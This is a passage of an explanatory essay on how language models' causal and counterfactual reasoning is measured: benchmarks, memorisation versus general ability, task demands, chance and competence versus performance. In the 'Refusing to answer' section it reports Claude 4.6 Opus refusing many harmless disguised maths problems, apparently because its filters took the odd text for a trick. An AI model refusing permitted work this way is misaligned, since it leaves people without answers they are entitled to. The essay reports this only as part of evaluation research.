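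GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 doesn't measure the share of questions it understood. GPT-5.4, which marked the answers, was instructed to be "adversarially strict" about links and to choose the lower score when in doubt, while the models were asked only for a careful and direct answer. An answer saying that without smartphones there would be fewer taxi apps could therefore lose marks for skipping a step that most readers can fill in. But skipped steps can't fully explain the score, because the CausalCoT prompt raised it only to 67.3.

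The marking seems fairly reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with human markers' scores, compared with 0.94 between the human markers, and using Claude Sonnet 5 as the marker didn't change the ranking. However, no humans answered the questions, so we don't know what a well-informed person would score. The share of supported links measures how clearly an answer states its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is true.

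### Necessary and sufficient causes

Pearl defined two probabilities that describe how an outcome Y depends on a condition X. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y would be false had X been false | X and Y are true)

and the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y would be true had X been true | X and Y are false)

Whenever the lamp in the example is lit, turning the switch off would have made it dark, so PN for the switch is 1. When the switch is off and the lamp is dark, turning the switch on would have lit it only if the bulb was intact. If the bulb is intact in 90% of such cases, PS is 0.9.

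*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) compares these probabilities with the ones a model's answers imply. In its main example, X is that a number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 3, and Y is that it is divisible by 6. If a number divisible by 6 weren't divisible by 3, it wouldn't be divisible by 6 either, so PN is 1. Of the 267 numbers that aren't divisible by 3, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.50.

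Each model had to say whether each number was divisible by 6, and then answer again under a changed assumption about divisibility by 3. GPT-4's answers implied a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.984 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.505, both very close to the true values. GPT-3.5 was almost flawless on the ordinary questions but made errors on more than 25% of the changed ones. On two other problems, about sums of three numbers and sharing sweets at a party, even GPT-4 didn't match the true values.

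The implied PN is very sensitive to mistakes. For this problem it comes from the formula

PN = [P(Y) − P(Y | do(X = false))] / P(X and Y)

Both P(Y) and P(X and Y) are 66/400, or 0.165. If a model wrongly says yes to 5% of the questions that assume a number isn't divisible by 3, its implied PN is (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or about 0.70. If it wrongly says yes to 20%, its implied PN is about −0.21, which can't be a probability. González and Nori take this as a reason to use PN and PS, since a model can have a low error rate and still have a poor grasp of what is necessary. One could also argue that the formula exaggerates small errors when the outcome is rare.

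The questions are also odd. Unlike a change of base, the supposition that 8 is divisible by 3 contradicts arithmetic, so rejecting the question would be a reasonable response.

Errors on different numbers can also cancel out, so a model's answers might give the right PN even if many of them are wrong. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues therefore checked necessity and sufficiency case by case in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024). They also trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, on both ordinary and what-if questions about the same situations.

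They tried this on three realistic problems, about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school maths. Training reduced the model's error rate on the relationship it had practised to 42–53% of its original level, depending on the training method. Training on ordinary questions alone reduced it to 82–86% of that level.

The gains carried over to some new relationships. After practising how A affects B and how B affects C, the model made roughly 30% to 40% fewer errors about how A affects C. But after practising how one cause affects one outcome, it made 17% to 104% more errors about how the same cause affects a different outcome. A model that had learned to trace the effects of any change shouldn't get worse in this way, so this one seems to have learned, in part, what usually happens to the outcome it practised.

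### Parrots

When a model answers that lung cancer would be rarer if fewer people smoked, it may be repeating something in its training text, because people have written a great deal about what causes what. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions in general by learning correlations among the statements of causal facts in that text. They add that the models of the time were weak even at repeating such facts.

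The objection has to be that the model only repeats what was in the text, like the boy who has memorised the fire chief's hundred facts and can't answer a question they don't cover. Learning from text isn't enough to support the objection, since people also learn most of what they know about lung cancer by reading.

Using invented words partly addresses this objection. Nobody had written about whether Nuv causes Druk, so a model has to use the rules in the question. GPT-4o with CoIn therefore couldn't have relied on memorized facts about Nuv when it answered every simple CounterBench question correctly.

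But a model can learn patterns as well as facts. In many causal chains, removing the first event removes the last, and a model could learn to give that answer whatever the events are called. Jin and colleagues found that replacing CLadder's nouns with nonsense words hardly changed scores, which would also be expected if models relied on the numbers and the phrasing. The random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on superficial features of CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench without further training, even though CounterBench's invented words were not in its training data. Several leading models did about as well in *The Illusion of What If*.

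Because CounterBench uses invented words, it also leaves out much of what we usually mean by understanding causes. It states every rule, so a careful person could get full marks without knowing what causes anything in the real world. WhatIfBench does require such knowledge, but its questions come from websites where people had already discussed many of the answers.

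## How much does a drop in accuracy show?

Suppose two pupils, Ann and Bob, each score 90% on a default task and 74% on a counterfactual variant. The default problems take 5 steps and the variants take 15.

Ann works everything out. She gets each step right 98% of the time, whatever the conditions are, so her scores are

default: 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

variant: 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

Bob has memorised the answers to 62% of the default problems. He works out the others, and all the variants, and gets 74% of those right. His mistakes come from misreading questions, so the number of steps makes no difference to him. His scores are

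default: 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.74 ≈ 0.90

variant: 0.74

Ann's drop has nothing to do with memory, and Bob's has nothing to do with difficulty. We can't tell the two cases apart from these two scores alone, but we can with other measurements.

| Measurement | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that take only 5 steps | 90% | 74% |
| Variants that take 30 steps | 55% | 74% |
| Default problems solved 20 times out of 20 | 13% | 62% |

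The last row assumes that both of them start afresh on every attempt, as a language model does, and make new mistakes each time.

Wrong answers are informative too. Ann's are slips, so they should be scattered. If Bob mistook a variant for a problem he remembered, he would give the old answer, which Ann would give only by accident. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, changed one number in each of a set of school maths problems that small DeepSeek models could solve without writing out any reasoning. When the largest of the models tried the changed English problems, the old answer still turned up for 32% of them, or 20% when the model could reason in writing. About a tenth of the changed problems happened to have the same answer as before, so these figures are upper limits on memorisation.

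### Was the changed task harder?

Wu and colleagues tried to choose variants that were as hard as the default tasks, but they admit that this is debatable for several of them. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

The melody task is harder to judge. A model had to name a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" begins C C G G A A G in C major, so its third note is G. In D major, the third note is A. Someone who remembers the tune as positions in a scale (1 1 5 5 6 6 5) can find both notes equally easily. Someone who remembers it in C must find the G and then move it up by a tone. Musicians often transpose this way, which makes the variant a two-step task whose first step is the default task.

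Wu and colleagues reply that both methods are open to the model, so needing the extra step may itself be a sign that it has learned the tune in a way too closely tied to one key. This seems right, and it means that difficulty can't always be separated from familiarity, because the number of steps in a task depends on the solver's method. But someone who transposes correctly has taken the key into account, so needing the extra step doesn't suggest that they fail to grasp how the note depends on the key.

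One control is to vary the difficulty of both tasks, for example by asking for later notes or adding longer numbers, and compare default problems with variants that take about as many steps. Another is to compare two equally complicated changes, such as the two swaps of compass directions. Ann would do equally well after either swap.

A model can also carry out the right steps under the wrong condition. The comprehension check is meant to catch this, and telling the model that a problem contains no errors makes it less likely to mistake the change for a misprint. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes failed the check under the new condition but passed the same check under the usual one, so a failed check is still some evidence that a model relies on the default.

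### What else does the test require?

A physics exam in French tests a student's French as well as her physics. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demand" for a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability they want to measure. Babies of six to nine months will look towards an object that someone names, long before they can say the name, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand.

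Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, gave 13 open models a more demanding and a less demanding version of each test. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer for the price of the coat is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right answer and the tempting one. To test grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one the model gave a higher probability.

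Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions, and the difference tended to be largest for the smallest models. This pattern was statistically clear for three of the four abilities, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. One model's abilities also showed up earlier in its training when the test was less demanding. A small model may therefore fail a test partly because of how researchers ask the questions.

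A less demanding test can also overstate what a model understands. A model that knows nothing will be right about half the time when it has only two answers to compare. In the puzzles like the one about the coat, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred strange answers that were neither.

In most changed-task experiments, the default task and the variant make the same extra demands, but these demands may still widen the gap in accuracy if they do more harm where an ability is weaker. Hu and Frank found this effect when they compared models, but they didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks. One could test for it by giving both tasks in a less demanding form and seeing whether the gap shrinks. For 27 + 62 in base 9, for example, one could check whether the model assigns a higher probability to 100, the correct answer, than to 89,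 the base-10 answer.

### Could it be chance?

If Ann took the two tests again with new questions, her scores would be slightly different. With n questions in each test, the standard error of the gap between 90% and 74% is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / n + 0.74 × 0.26 / n)

With 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is 5.3 points, so a measured gap of 16 points is compatible with a true gap of about 6 to 26. With 1,000 questions, the range is about 13 to 19. Chance can't explain GPT-4's fall from 98% to 39% when the base changed from 10 to 9, but it could easily explain why GPT-4 placed 31 guitar chords correctly in one altered tuning and 29 in another.

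Researchers can also miss a real drop in accuracy if the tests are small. With 100 questions in each test, they would usually fail to detect a drop from 90% to 85%.

Making each variant from one of the default questions keeps the two tests from differing in which questions they happen to include. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a model solves 20 only in the original version and 4 only in the changed version. The gap is again 16 points, but its standard error is now 4.6 points. Asking the same few questions many times gives a more precise measure of how the model does on those questions, but doesn't show whether they are typical.

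### Refusing to answer

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers, writing words backwards, mixing two problems together letter by letter, and laying the text out in a grid so that it ran back and forth. Each disguise is reversible and leaves the answer the same. The prompt described the disguise and told the model to undo it first, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

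On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The last two drops were similar in size but had mainly different causes. Claude lost most of its marks by refusing to answer, especially when the disguise rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the strange text as an attempt to trick the model. The open models lost marks mostly through failed attempts, though some of these may have been cut off, because any answer that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens counted as wrong.

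A refusal is a failure to someone who needs an answer, but it is almost no evidence of what the model can work out. Suppose a model refuses half of the problems and solves 90% of the others. Its score is 45%, but if it had tried the rest, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 95%. The 90% isn't a safe estimate either, because the refused problems may have been harder than the ones it answered. Researchers should report refusals separately, and could try rewording the prompt until the model attempts the problem.

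Accuracy can also depend a lot on whether the model can read the disguised question. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the snake ran along the rows, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns, even though the mathematics was the same.

Even an undisguised problem can become harder because of what comes before it in the prompt. In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last one. All five open models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. This is another reason to make the default task's prompt as long as the variant's.

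### What if there is hardly any drop?

Undoing a disguise gives GPT-5.4 a published competition problem that may well have been in its training text. Its 3% drop in accuracy shows that it can decode the text, but it could have memorized some of the solutions.

Wu and colleagues also couldn't be sure how rare their changed conditions were in the training text, so the gaps for new conditions might be larger than those they measured. They tried to stop models from doing the usual task and converting the result. For instance, when a model had to write a program that drew a house upside down, they forbade it to use the command that rotates a drawing. Converting ThonPy to Python takes more than subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets, because the same brackets also look up entries by label, and numbers used as labels must stay the same.

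Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested language models on made-up languages. "Stochastic parrot" is a phrase for the idea that language models only stitch text together according to which words tend to go with which. The researchers described each language in words, without examples, and gave it rules that go against the usual patterns of text. They ran each set of rules 50 times on GPT-4o, the open models OLMo and Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

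Their simplest test uses a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt includes the list, but the model has to write an ordinary English story. In another, the same pairs are the building blocks of a new language, and the model has to write a story in that language. The pairs made up 0.2% of GPT-4o's typical story in the first case and 57% in the second. For Qwen with written reasoning, the figures were 2% and 63%. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, showed hardly any difference.

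Copying can't explain these results, since both prompts contained the same list. But the test is easy, because a model could do well by stringing the pairs together at random. The translation tasks are more convincing. They combine rules about vocabulary, word endings and word order, and in one of them the right answer shares no characters with the prompt. Some models still produced translations that matched the answer key exactly.

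The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. The models therefore probably hadn't seen the languages before, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training text, and a search for exact phrases would miss a similar puzzle worded differently.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction when it goes against the usual patterns of text, not that they understand as people do. They also concede that nearly anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. Their results are good evidence against the view that models track only which symbols tend to occur together. But they have no default task for comparison, so their results can't show how much the strangeness of the rules lowered the models' scores.

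### Memorising and learning at the same time

In one kind of puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knaves." B can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't call himself a knave. So B is lying, and A is a knight. If B instead says "At least one of us is a knave," he can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true. So B is a knight, which makes A's statement false and A a knave. Someone who repeated a memorised answer to the first version would get both characters wrong.

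*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* turns this idea into a score:

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

A model that solves every practice puzzle, but only half of them after a small change, scores 0.5. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles at a time, and scores on the practice puzzles with eight characters reached about 0.5. These scores look like a sign of recitation, and the models probably were reciting much of the time.

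But the models also got better at puzzles they hadn't been trained on. Training on puzzles with one number of characters generally helped with other numbers. GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles at first, but after training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so it can't have memorised them. Llama, unlike GPT-4o mini, improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, perhaps because the rest of each answer was right.

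In the simple mixture of memorisation and general ability, both can grow together. If training raises the share of default answers a model remembers from 20% to 70%, and the success rate of its general procedure from 10% to 50%, the gap between default and variant almost doubles, from 18 points to 35, even though the model's success rate on the variant has risen fivefold. A growing gap is therefore not evidence that a model is losing its general ability.

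Even with the ability they had gained, the models' accuracy was close to zero on puzzles in which knights were the liars. The models seem to have learned to solve new puzzles only when knights tell the truth, much as a model might learn to add only in base 10.

### A correction after ordinary addition

Researchers can sometimes check a model's method by looking inside it. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked for 3 + 3. With 16 examples, the model gave the intended answer, 7 in this case, 86% of the time. The researchers traced the extra 1 mainly to six attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from earlier in the text to later. When they replaced these heads' output with their output from ordinary addition, the model went back to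 ordinary answers every time. Replacing the output of six other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The model was apparently doing the usual sum and then adding 1.

It seems to have treated base 8 in the same way. The sum 60 + 16 is 76 in both base 8 and base 10, so it needs no correction, but 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. Gemma correctly kept the base-10 answer in 93% of the sums that needed no correction, but it failed to correct the answer properly in more than 80% of those that did. Sums like 60 + 16 can hide this weakness, and Wu and colleagues left them out.

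Gemma had to answer without writing out its steps, so a larger model that reasons in writing may well use a better method. But the example shows that a model can take account of a changed condition and still use the default method for most of the task.

### New proofs

In 2026, AI systems solved several well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, in some cases with proofs that a computer has checked. This shows that AI systems can do more than repeat answers they have seen, because nobody had written these proofs before. The proofs can't be lucky guesses either, because a long proof fails if one step is wrong.

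They don't show how much of each proof came from combining known methods, which is also how human mathematicians do much of their work. They also don't show how reliably the same systems would handle a familiar problem with one word changed. A system that makes many attempts at many hard problems can produce impressive proofs and still make careless mistakes on easy problems.

A proof can also be correct without showing what its result depends on. Suppose someone proves that n² + n is even whenever n is a prime number greater than 2. Such primes are odd, the square of an odd number is odd, and two odd numbers add up to an even one. Every step is right, but n² + n is even for *every* whole number, so it makes no difference whether n is prime. A proof-checking program would accept the proof without showing this. We would have to ask the person what happens when n isn't prime to find out whether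 they had noticed.

### Competence and performance

A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a nervous student can fail despite knowing it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) accordingly distinguish performance, which is how well a system's behaviour meets some standard, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers warn that a good score may not show competence, but treat a bad score as showing that the model lacks it.

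They list three things that can hide a model's competence: extra task demands, too little computation before answering, and interference between methods. Interference occurred in experiments on small networks that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network developed a general method while it still had memorised answers, which interfered with that method until later training removed them. Recitation can therefore lower the score of a model that also has a general method.

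Someone could excuse any failure by saying that the conditions weren't "ideal". Millière and Rathkopf try to prevent this by accepting an extra demand as an excuse only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Writing "1" or "2" to say which sentence is grammatical is clearly independent of knowing grammar. It is less clear whether counting letters in a reshuffled alphabet is separate from reasoning by analogy, but Millière and Rathkopf side with those who think it is.

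Researchers often judge a model against people's scores, and the comparison isn't always fair. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Wu and colleagues had no human scores. They suggest that people might also do worse under changed conditions when time is short, but have the competence to adapt given enough time to think. This is plausible, but models should get the same allowance. They partly grant this, and point out that GPT-4 still had a gap in three of its four unusual bases when given worked examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a more general double standard that requires models to be nearly perfect but treats people's mistakes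 as mere slips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against the opposite mistake of reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily.

People may be the only clear example we have of minds that reason in language, and Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. But they deny that a model must therefore work as people do. In their view, a model that uses an unfamiliar but general method of addition can add, while one that looks up sums in a huge table can't, because it would have no method for a sum that isn't in the table.

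Human scores are probably most useful as a measure of difficulty. If the scores of people given the same instructions and enough time also fall from 90% to 74%, the variant is probably just harder. If their scores don't fall, as with the children who solved letter puzzles equally well with unfamiliar symbols, difficulty is a less likely explanation for a model's drop. But a human score isn't a pass mark for understanding, because most adults would do badly at four-digit sums in base 11 without pen and paper, including many who could explain exactly how the answer depends on the base.
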